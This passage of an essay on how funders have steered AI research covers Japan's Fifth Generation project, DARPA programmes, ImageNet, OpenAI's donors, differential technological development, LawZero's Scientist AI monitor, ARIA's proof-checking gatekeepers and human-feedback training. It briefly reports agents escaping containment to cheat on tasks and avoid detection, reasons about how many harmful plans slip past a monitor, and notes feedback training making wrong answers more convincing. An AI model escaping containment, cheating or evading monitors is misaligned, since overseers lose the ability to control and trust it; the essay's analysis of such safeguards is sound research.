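The dollar figures also don't transfer directly to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000 and may be useless for a different project, whereas an AI researcher can run a new kind of experiment on the same chips. AI researchers also change topics in large numbers when they see a reason to. Rajiv Movva and colleagues studied about 17,000 papers on language models and found that about half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from other parts of computer science. These researchers went where the results, jobs and attention were, without a funder paying them $1 million a year to move. This suggests that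 grants do little to draw researchers away from those things and are hardly needed to draw researchers toward them.

The general finding seems to hold outside medicine. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that the effort of learning new material affected how they moved between topics. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the worse the new work did, in every type of field and funding they examined. This was true even of scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, when the need was obvious.

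### Two large bets on hand-built methods

Governments have tried to direct AI research with much larger sums. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to overtake American computing. Its engineers planned to use logic programming, in which a program is a set of statements and the computer runs it by proving things from them. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, describe the goals as developing tools for applications that need a lot of deduction, and parallel computers fast enough to run them. A typical workstation could make about 100,000 logical inferences a second, and the planners wanted at least 100 million.

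Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The engineers built several working machines, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few people had any reason to buy specialised ones. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. The *New York Times* reported that week that Japan's own computer industry had not wanted the technology, and that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers (reprinted by Watkins in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*).

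IBM spent more than three times the project's budget on research and development in 1982 alone. The project's biggest effect may have been on foreign governments, which started their own programmes because they feared falling behind.

One of these programmes was DARPA's Strategic Computing in the United States. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed creating a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The agency planned to improve chips, parallel computers and AI software together, then combine them in a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

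The most important software was supposed to be a general-purpose expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists. DARPA hoped for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second. Two companies tried to build a general-purpose system, but neither succeeded, so developers had to write a separate one for each task. Some were useful. One, which planned military transport, is said to have saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme spent on AI.

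Computer vision did even worse, and DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle. Its planners had estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, which was 250 to 3,300 times more than the 30 to 40 million that suitable computers could manage. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, closing that gap would take 16 to 24 years. DARPA wanted the vehicle by the early 1990s, but at that rate computers would not be fast enough until some time between 1999 and 2007. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race that DARPA held for a $2 million prize. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly suggests that it was too early for many of the programme's goals.

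Neither government managed to make AI depend on hand-written rules, so neither changed its long-run direction. Strategic Computing's managers had a billion dollars and a detailed plan, but as Roland and Shiman put it, "the program went where the technology allowed it to go". There is also little sign that either government delayed neural networks. Strategic Computing even helped pay for ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University.

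### Shared tests for speech recognition

Speech recognition was one of Strategic Computing's successes. Researchers met or exceeded the original goals, which included recognising a vocabulary of 10,000 words in continuous speech from any speaker. They did so even though DARPA had given up on the subject in the 1970s and American researchers had then gone about a decade with almost no government support.

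When funding resumed in 1986, the DARPA manager Charles Wayne attached a condition. Every group would work on the same task with the same recordings, and a neutral government laboratory would score their systems on new recordings that none of them had heard. The usual score is the word error rate:

error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Many researchers disliked being tested like schoolchildren. But Wayne could use the scores to show sceptical officials that their money was producing progress, and researchers could see which ideas worked. People who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Some groups joined without DARPA funding because they wanted to use the data and compare results.

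A funder can use a test like this without knowing which method is best. The test favours whatever lowers the error rate, which in speech recognition meant statistical methods trained on more and more data. IBM had been developing such methods since the 1970s, so the methods would probably have won without DARPA, but the tests most likely made that happen several years sooner.

They also changed how the field works. Shared data and public rankings spread to translation, vision and most of machine learning, and are still used long after the original grants ran out. In terms of Page's example about switching between methods, Wayne changed the standing conditions instead of paying for a temporary push. However, Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarking helped turn AI into a monoculture, in which researchers pursue whatever raises a score and neglect what is harder to measure.

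### CIFAR and ImageNet

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported neural network research when few others would. It helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it approved a programme led by Hinton that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and paid for meetings, visits and some research time. The programme probably cost less than $1 million a year. CIFAR paid these researchers to continue in a direction they had already chosen, and put them in touch with the few others who shared it. It did not have to pay them to change direction, which Myers's study found to be expensive.

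Fei-Fei Li, then a new professor at Princeton, had even less encouragement. In 2007 she began to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than anything vision researchers had used. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she and a student calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. They finished in about two by hiring people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Three people checked each of the 14 million images. At an invented price of one cent per check, those 42 million checks would cost $420,000, a small sum for DARPA but enough to strain one laboratory's budget. The journalist Dave Gershgorn reported in 2017 that Li had won none of the federal grants she applied for to build ImageNet.

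Few people noticed ImageNet when it came out in 2009, so Li turned part of it into an annual contest. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used an established method and made little progress. In 2012 AlexNet, from Hinton's group, had the right object among its five guesses for 85% of the pictures, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner.

Deep learning would probably have succeeded without ImageNet or the people CIFAR had supported, although AlexNet depended on both. Hinton's group had already used graphics chips to train a speech recognition network in 2009, with surprisingly good results. In 2011 a Swiss team led by Dan Cireşan and Jürgen Schmidhuber won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a convolutional network that was also trained on graphics chips. Even so, CIFAR and ImageNet had a great deal of influence for so little money, because without them the breakthrough might have come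 a few years later, perhaps first in speech.

### Picking winners afterwards

People remember CIFAR's programme because neural networks won, so its success is weak evidence that small grants to stubborn outsiders work and large government plans don't. Suppose 20 charities each support a different unfashionable method, and each method has an independent 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If one does, its supporters will look wise and nobody will write about the other 19, even though all 20 charities chose equally well.

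The failures are also hard to classify. Strategic Computing included expert systems, which disappointed, and speech recognition, which did very well. An official in 1983 would have had good reasons to expect the opposite, because expert systems had just become a commercial success and speech recognition had recently lost its funding.

The tests and ImageNet did not depend on a correct forecast of which method would work. Li did not build ImageNet for neural networks and was amazed when one won the contest. Paying for a good test or a large dataset lets a funder learn which method works, whereas a funder who pays for a particular method has to guess in advance. CIFAR did make such a guess, but it spent little enough that it could have afforded to be wrong.

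### OpenAI's donors

OpenAI is the most important recent example of charitable funding in AI. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and others, but received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The donations to OpenAI may have sped up AI considerably. They paid for the team that released GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-2 in early 2019, when it was not obvious that a program trained to predict text would be worth much. By the time Microsoft invested, OpenAI had results to show and a staff who believed in making these models far bigger. GPT-3 followed in 2020. If OpenAI had needed revenue from its first year, it might have worked on something else.

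Several facts count against this. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on eight graphics chips in about a month, so many universities could have afforded it. Google, which had invented the Transformer, released BERT, another model pretrained on large amounts of text, only four months after GPT-1. OpenAI's founders were famous and well connected, and could probably have raised $130 million from investors. Google's DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018 alone, so OpenAI's donors were not the only people willing to pay for general AI research.

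Google therefore had enough money. The donors paid for a second group of able people with different ideas about what to try, and that group chose to scale up text prediction sooner than its richer rivals did. That fits the earlier suggestion of a delay of more than a year, but much less than a decade, for models like GPT-4. The donations probably account for some of that delay and the founders' reputations for the rest.

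OpenAI's donors had mainly wanted to influence the form and use of AI. In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and encouraged its staff to publish. Within a few years, it was selling access to its models and keeping many of the details secret. The donors had a lasting effect on when powerful language models arrived and who built them, but lost most of their influence over the models' form and use once investors were supplying the money.

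### The balance between public and private money

A public agency today has far less influence over AI than DARPA had in the 1980s. Stanford's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from about 60% a year earlier. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that companies' share of the computing power in its data had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%.

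The budgets are even less equal. US government agencies outside defence spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. The five companies discussed earlier planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than 200 times as much, though not all of that is for AI. A typical AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) receives about $20 million over five years, which Meta would spend in a little over an hour at its planned rate for 2026.

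Universities and charities therefore can't hope to train the most capable models, or even repeat many of the experiments behind them. They can still work on topics that companies neglect, if there are enough of these and researchers are willing to study them.

### Have research topics narrowed?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues measured the variety of topics in AI papers posted online. Variety increased at first, as people applied deep learning to new problems, then stopped growing and perhaps began to fall. They found the same pattern when they changed how they identified AI papers and grouped them into topics. Companies concentrated more than universities on subjects useful to the digital economy, such as language, vision and information retrieval. Smaller universities seemed to help preserve variety.

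Later studies give mixed evidence. Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that AI researchers increasingly relied on a few popular datasets, and that datasets from just 12 institutions accounted for more than half of recorded uses. But Movva and colleagues found that work on language models spread into new areas, including a twentyfold rise in papers about computers and society. Industry's share of language model papers fell between 2019 and 2023, largely because Google and other big companies published less. Paper counts therefore miss a growing part of what companies study.

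AI may also narrow the sciences that use it. In a January 2026 study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but as a group they covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. The team suggests that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

A narrower field isn't necessarily worse. If one general method replaces 20 specialised ones, the number of topics falls because researchers have learned something. Klinger and colleagues measured how varied the papers were, but they didn't measure how many good ideas people missed. The harm from narrowing depends on whether anyone still studies the alternatives closely enough to notice if one starts to work, and in some areas that may require only a handful of people.

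### What a grant adds

Suppose a foundation pays ten researchers for three years to work on a neglected kind of AI. If six of them would have done the same work with other funding, the grant adds the work of only four people, or 12 of the 30 researcher-years it pays for.

This is half a year's work in a field that already does 24 researcher-years a year, and three years' work in a field that does four. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, the grant costs $9 million in either field.

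| Size of the field without the grant | Progress brought forward if labour is the only limit | Progress brought forward if compute is a limit too | Cost per year gained if labour is the only limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 researcher-years a year | 6 months | About 3 months | $18 million |
| 4 researcher-years a year | 3 years | About 17 months | $3 million |

The column for limited compute uses the formula from the debate about Anthropic's research, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the small field's staff without adding compute makes it only 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Over three years, the field gains 1.4 extra years of progress instead of three. The formula describes a frontier lab and might not suit a small academic field, but the foundation would do better to spend some of its $9 million on chips.

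The full gain also takes three years to build up. If the small field needed just 12 more researcher-years to reach its goal, it would get there in 18 months instead of three years, and the grant would save only 18 months.

The money paid to the six isn't entirely wasted, because whoever would have funded them can now support something else. But the four extra people have stopped doing other work that may also have been valuable. And if they are established scientists from another subject, Myers's results suggest that $300,000 a year may be far too little to attract them.

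AI agents could change the calculation. If they let the larger field do ten times as much work, 12 extra researcher-years of human labour bring it forward by only 18 days. The small field gets the same increase only if somebody pays for agents to work on it. A foundation might then achieve more by buying AI labour and compute for a few people who know the subject well than by hiring ten.

### Tests and datasets

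Grants have the most effect where few others are funding the work, and their effects last longest when they produce something other people keep using. Tests and datasets are particularly useful for this, because once they exist, a company with thousands of times the funder's budget may work on the problem at its own expense.

Protein folding shows how far grants can influence what AI is used for. Since 1971 public funders have supported the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit the structures they have measured, and since 1994 researchers have held a regular contest to predict new ones. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of those structures and demonstrated its success in that contest. If each structure cost $100,000 to measure, a common rough estimate, the training data cost about $17 billion. Most of the scientists who produced the data were not thinking about AI, but their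 work made protein folding an unusually attractive problem for a lab with a general method and a lot of compute.

A new test can be much cheaper. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered over $1 million in prizes for solving them with limited compute. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5%, using far more compute than the prize rules allowed. The test drew a leading lab's attention to a weakness in its models, but the organisers could not make the lab fix it with little compute, as they had hoped. Funders who care how a problem is solved have to include that in the score, for instance by measuring energy use or how well people can check the answer.

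### Hardware

Researchers who want to try unusual ideas often can't get the expensive hardware they need. DARPA tried to help in two ways in the 1980s. Its MOSIS service combined chip designs from many researchers on one silicon wafer, so that each paid only a small part of the cost. It also bought computers for AI laboratories, many of them specialised machines for running LISP programs. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* judges the purchases much less successful than MOSIS. Roland and Shiman note that DARPA was buying LISP machines just as researchers were moving to ordinary workstations. MOSIS avoided that problem because researchers could use it for any design and its managers kept the manufacturing up to date.

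The Scaling Compute programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has £42 million to find ways of cutting the cost of AI computation more than a thousandfold. It supports several approaches, including chips that calculate with physical processes other than ordinary digital logic. In August 2025 Normal Computing, one of the participating companies, announced that it had finished designing a test chip that uses the random noise in its circuits, which companies usually treat as a nuisance.

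A finished test chip falls far short of a thousandfold saving on a complete AI system, which also has to move data, run reliably and support useful software. The programme's whole budget is about what it cost to develop a single commercial chip when Hooker wrote about the hardware lottery, so ARIA can't use it to bring a new type of computer to market. It can pay for the early comparisons that show whether a larger investor should try. If Arthur's model applies, such help is most useful before one option has a long lead.

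The bitter lesson is no reason to oppose such a programme, because a new chip that makes learning and search cheaper would add to the growth in compute on which Sutton's argument depends. The risk is that standard chips improve faster than the new one, as they did while Japan's engineers were building logic machines.

### People and neglected methods

Funders can also influence who enters a field. This may be cheaper than persuading established scientists to move, but newcomers face obstacles too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined admissions to PhD programmes and found that applicants from another discipline were at a disadvantage even before they had a reputation to lose. Those who got in were also less likely to graduate. But a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions.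 A foundation that wants physicists to study neural networks might therefore start by paying for them to visit AI laboratories in the summer, where they can meet researchers who could recommend them.

To test whether longer grants encourage risky work, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms and asked how they would use them. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on anyone else. A young researcher who needs another job in five years can't risk a project that produces nothing. If funders want young researchers to try neglected methods, they may have to offer job security, or promise in advance to count a careful negative result as a success.

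Some funders now pay for whole teams. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, the NSF's new X-Labs programme uses about 2% of the agency's research budget and builds on independent labs that charities have supported. One such lab maintains Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. X-Labs is too new to have comparable results.

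Grants can also fund open models, which companies may not supply. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build models whose data, code and weights anyone can examine. The institute released Olmo 3, a new family of such models, that November. They are less capable than the best commercial models, but outsiders can use them for experiments that require knowing exactly what a model was trained on. Programmes aimed at safety raise further questions about timing, because the same research can make AI more capable.

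### When the bitter lesson counts against a proposal

Sutton's argument gives funders good reason to doubt proposals to write down knowledge that a larger model could learn from available data, especially if the researchers expect the result to become a permanent part of general-purpose AI. DARPA's universal expert system is a clear example. A reviewer today should be suspicious of a plan to improve language models by writing thousands of rules about grammar or everyday objects.

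But the same method can be a bad investment for one user and a good one for another. Suppose a hand-built addition to a model helps as much as eight times the compute would today, and this multiplier halves each time the user's compute grows tenfold. The addition stops helping after a thousandfold increase. A frontier lab whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year reaches that point in about five years. A hospital with a constant budget, whose compute grows 1.4-fold a year as chips improve, can benefit for about 20 years, unless it can rent the lab's model. A reviewer can ask applicants to measure how the benefit changes over at least three sizes of model, which would cost little compared with a large project that fails.

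The lesson barely applies where data will stay scarce, as with very rare diseases. It also doesn't apply to knowledge that people use to check a system's work. People wrote Lean's rules of logic by hand, and those rules become more useful as compute grows, because a learning program can attempt a proof millions of times and reliably find out which attempts are correct.

Reviewers also shouldn't reject a method merely because it does worse than a Transformer in its first experiments. By that standard, they would have rejected neural networks for decades. They should ask whether the method improves faster with scale than a Transformer does, and whether the applicants have enough compute to find out. If they don't, the funder may learn more from larger grants to fewer groups than from many small grants that all end before the decisive experiment.

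## Developing safer technology first

Funders who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to get a protection against it built first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called this strategy differential technological development. He thought nobody could reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because so many independent powers would have to enforce a ban. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore wanted people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

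The strategy can work even if people eventually acquire every important capability that technology makes possible. Anders Sandberg discusses this conjecture in *Differential Technology Development* and argues that the order would still matter. For example, vaccines could have been developed before Europeans crossed the oceans, which could have spared the Americas terrible epidemics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous technology will arrive in 2030 and a protection against it in 2033, and that each unprotected year carries a 5% chance of disaster. The risk over those three years is about 14%. If a funder brings the protection forward by two years, the risk falls to 5%.

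Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, a paper that Sandberg co-wrote, describe three kinds of protective technology:

- A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as a coded lock does on a nuclear weapon.
- A defensive technology leaves the danger unchanged but reduces the harm, as a vaccine does with a virus.
- A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as a solar farm does when it replaces a coal plant.

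Sandberg's clearest example of good ordering is encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption in use, so cryptographers started designing replacements many years before anyone could build one. The US standards agency published the first replacements in 2024, though companies and governments still have to install them.

### When the strategy can work

People have to recognise the protective technology early, speed it up without speeding up the danger just as much, and then get it used.

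Protective technology can be hard to recognise. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth speeding up. He knew it was dangerous, but thought it could help control other technologies, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would classify superintelligence as protective today. He also notes that a missile shield protects a country but could make it more willing to strike first. Sandberg describes the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for his work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber.

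Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, such as the energy released by a nuclear reaction. They are harder to predict for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, and AI is among the most general-purpose.

Speeding up a technology requires less agreement than slowing one down. A ban can fail if a single developer breaks it, while a protective project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of paying for such a project, and they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. For the same reason, a dangerous project can go ahead if just one funder wrongly believes it is protective. Sandberg expects the best results from neglected, unglamorous technologies that improve on something people already have.

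*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) doubts the part of the strategy that involves slowing AI, because it may take more coordination than people can manage. It also argues that delaying advanced AI would eventually stop being worthwhile, because each extra year of safety research would probably help less than the one before, while other dangerous technologies kept advancing.

A safety technology protects nobody until people use it. The US government began requiring coded locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but military officers resented them and installation lagged for years. According to one account Sandberg cites, officers may even have set the codes to all zeros.

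### How solar power became cheap

Solar power is the best-known substitute that governments deliberately made competitive. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and satellite builders soon began buying cells because they had few other sources of electricity in orbit. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States and Japan paid for solar research. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of new panels about €0.50 per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the normal price of electricity. Chinese manufacturers then built large factories to meet the demand.

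The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total amount ever shipped has doubled:

price = starting price × 0.8^(number of doublings)

Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in total production, would therefore cut the price by 89%. Between 1976 and 2019, total capacity grew almost two-million-fold, or about 21 doublings. The formula predicts that the price would fall from $106 to about $1 per watt, adjusted for inflation, but the actual price in 2019 was $0.38. By about 2020, 66 years after the Bell Labs cell, solar farms in the sunniest places were producing some of the cheapest electricity in history.

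Cheaper panels sell better, so the curve doesn't prove that subsidies made panels cheap. In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed more of the fall in cost to research and larger factories than to practice on the production line. They concluded that policies that created demand had encouraged both the research and the larger factories.

The total cost of such a policy depends heavily on the price of the established option. Suppose a substitute costs $4 a unit, the established option costs $1, and manufacturers have made a million units of the substitute so far. If the substitute's cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, cumulative production has to grow 74-fold before the substitute costs $1, and buyers need about $30 million in subsidies along the way. If the established option costs only 50 cents, production has to grow 639-fold and the subsidies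 come to about $146 million.

Germany paid far more than that. Manuel Frondel and colleagues estimated in 2014 that its promises to panel owners would cost over €100 billion. Much of the benefit went to other countries, which could buy panels that German electricity customers had helped make cheap.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can hold back a technology only when it has a good substitute. Drago replies that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until people paid to create one. He's right, but the substitute has not yet removed the danger. In 2024, solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising.

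### Why AI is harder than energy

Solar developers had decades, as Drago acknowledges. At the current pace of AI, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year safety project, and the project's results would still have to be useful at the end.

Solar also competed mainly with coal, and electricity from a new coal plant cost about the same in 2019 as in 2009. A safer kind of AI, by contrast, has to catch up with products that improve every few months, which is the expensive case in the subsidy example.

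Electricity from a solar panel is the same product as electricity from coal while the sun shines. But an AI system that is safer because it can't act by itself is a different product from one that can, and many customers want the one that can. Solar panels benefited from directed technical change because each sale made it more profitable to improve them, and safer AI will benefit in the same way only if people buy it.

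Finally, a country that overpaid for solar power in 2005 lost some money but didn't fall dangerously behind its rivals, which is what AI developers and governments fear. Germany's solar subsidies looked like a bad deal because other countries benefited from them too, but the same kind of spillover could help with AI safety. If a lab publishes a cheap safety method, its rivals can easily adopt it.

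### What a safer method costs

The bitter lesson also implies that a safer method relying on hand-built structure may match ordinary AI today but fall behind as compute grows. Anyone judging a proposal should therefore ask whether the method improves with compute and how much worse it performs than ordinary AI.

At the compute growth rate used earlier, a safer method that needs 10% more compute would put a frontier lab about 25 days behind, while one that needs ten times the compute would put it about 20 months behind. An insurer, a large customer or a regulator could easily make the 25-day delay worth accepting. If the disadvantage grows with scale, a fixed subsidy will not cover it for long.

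### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the neural network researchers CIFAR supported, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He objects to building AI systems as agents that pursue goals. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

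LawZero wants to build a system called Scientist AI that only makes predictions. In the design that Bengio and his co-authors published in 2025, one part generates possible explanations of the data, and another uses those explanations to estimate the probability of an answer. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that Scientist AI will have no memory or goals. It could check other AI systems. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

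Suppose an agent wants to run an unfamiliar command. Scientist AI gives a 70% probability to an explanation on which the command is harmless, 20% to one on which it has a 1% chance of causing damage, and 10% to one on which it has a 50% chance. The overall probability of damage is 5.2%:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.052

If the limit is 1%, the program blocks the command, even though the most likely explanation is that it's harmless. A system that used only that explanation would have allowed the command.

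Scientist AI does fairly well on the question about compute, because it is supposed to learn its explanations from data, without people writing them, and Bengio and his co-authors expect more compute to bring its estimates closer to the correct probabilities. But the agents it checks will improve as well. If Scientist AI misses 1% of harmful plans and an agent tries 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A stronger agent can find more plans to try, so Scientist AI has to improve fast enough to keep up.

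How much performance companies lose depends on how they use Scientist AI. If they replaced their agents with a system that only answers questions, they would give up much of what they are paying for. Using it to check their agents would add some running costs and some false alarms. If agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, a system that wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones will block about 1,000 of them. LawZero's first proposal also included using Scientist AI for scientific research, but recent coverage mostly describes it as a guardrail, which is probably easier to get companies to adopt.

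LawZero has raised a lot of money for a safety project. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, while The Logic puts the initial sum at about US$30 million and mentions a later grant from the Gates Foundation. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million, from Canada and Germany. The money will help open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Developing one leading model from scratch could use all of this funding, so LawZero will probably have to build on models that others have trained.

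The main result by late 2026 was theoretical. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system will be safe if certain assumptions hold. LawZero had not publicly shown that Scientist AI can judge the strongest agents' plans better than an ordinary language model.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the British agency behind Scaling Compute, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA named Bengio scientific director of the programme, but its method is quite different from LawZero's. The programme relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended.

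In the original plan, an AI system might control a power grid as follows:

1. People write a mathematical model of the grid and state what must not happen, such as a blackout.
2. The AI system designs a controller and a proof that, according to the model, the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit.
3. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and refuses to run the controller if the proof fails.

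The Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered £18 million of this to a single organisation for the programme's machine learning work. ARIA cancelled the grant soon after applications closed in October 2025. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected. He said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon "by default".

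In May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million now goes towards open-source tools that let AI agents produce and check proofs at scale. Ammann also thinks governments have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The programme, which will end in late 2027, therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

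The bitter lesson explains why ARIA dropped the specialised AI but kept the tools. General models were about to overtake the specialised AI before ARIA had paid for it, but tools like Lean become more useful as those models improve. Dalrymple suggests that AI companies could also train their models with these tools, since a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of test cases.

The mathematical models are a weaker point. If the model of the grid assumes that no more than two power lines fail at once, and a storm brings down three, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the real grid. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking such assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme funds tools to help them. If AI can also write good models of complicated systems, the modelling might improve with compute as well, but people would still have to decide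 what counts as acceptable harm.

Requiring a proof also rules out good actions that nobody can prove safe. That drawback is tolerable for a firewall, where engineers can state exactly what traffic to allow, but it would be severe for an assistant that answers open-ended questions. Dalrymple's favoured first demonstration is a verified firewall that would protect connections between parts of power grids and water systems. DARPA showed about a decade earlier that verified software can be much more secure.

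By late 2026, ARIA had funded a lot of theory and some infrastructure, and it was still inviting proposals in cybersecurity. It had not met the original goal of demonstrating frontier AI running a major real-world system under mathematical guarantees.

### Training on human feedback

AI companies have been much quicker to adopt training on human feedback, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed partly for safety reasons. People often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, but they can usually say which of two results is better. In 2017 the researchers used about 900 such comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

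For a language model, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the network predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

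In 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the feedback stage took less than 2% as much compute as the original training. Because the method improved the product for little extra compute, developers didn't need safety reasons to use it. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, and the other leading labs adopted versions of their own.

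The weakness of training on human feedback is that it rewards whatever people approve of, which isn't always what is true or safe. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this training made a model's wrong answers more convincing. The rate at which people with limited time approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. More compute doesn't make human judges better. Labs increasingly use AI for some of the judging, which does improve with compute, but then they also have to trust the AI judge.

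### Whether such work helps or hurts

Work on safer technology can speed up the danger as well as the protection. Suppose a project brings forward a reliable way to control very capable AI by eight months, and very capable AI itself by three. People gain five months of safety, but they would lose five if the figures were reversed.

Critics of training on human feedback can point out that it helped turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment and new competitors into AI. Defenders can answer that the method also gave labs their first practical way to make language models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

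OpenAI was not the only company training assistants on human feedback. Anthropic published a paper on one in April 2022 and DeepMind did the same that September, both before ChatGPT appeared. If OpenAI had not used the method, another company would probably have released a popular product based on it within a year or two. This reduces both the harm and the benefit attributable to OpenAI's work by about the same amount.

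Training AI with human feedback has well-established commercial benefits, but its benefit for controlling AI more capable than the people judging it is still mostly a hope. A protective technology should help safety much more than it helps everything else, so human feedback is a poor example of differential development, even if it was worth doing.

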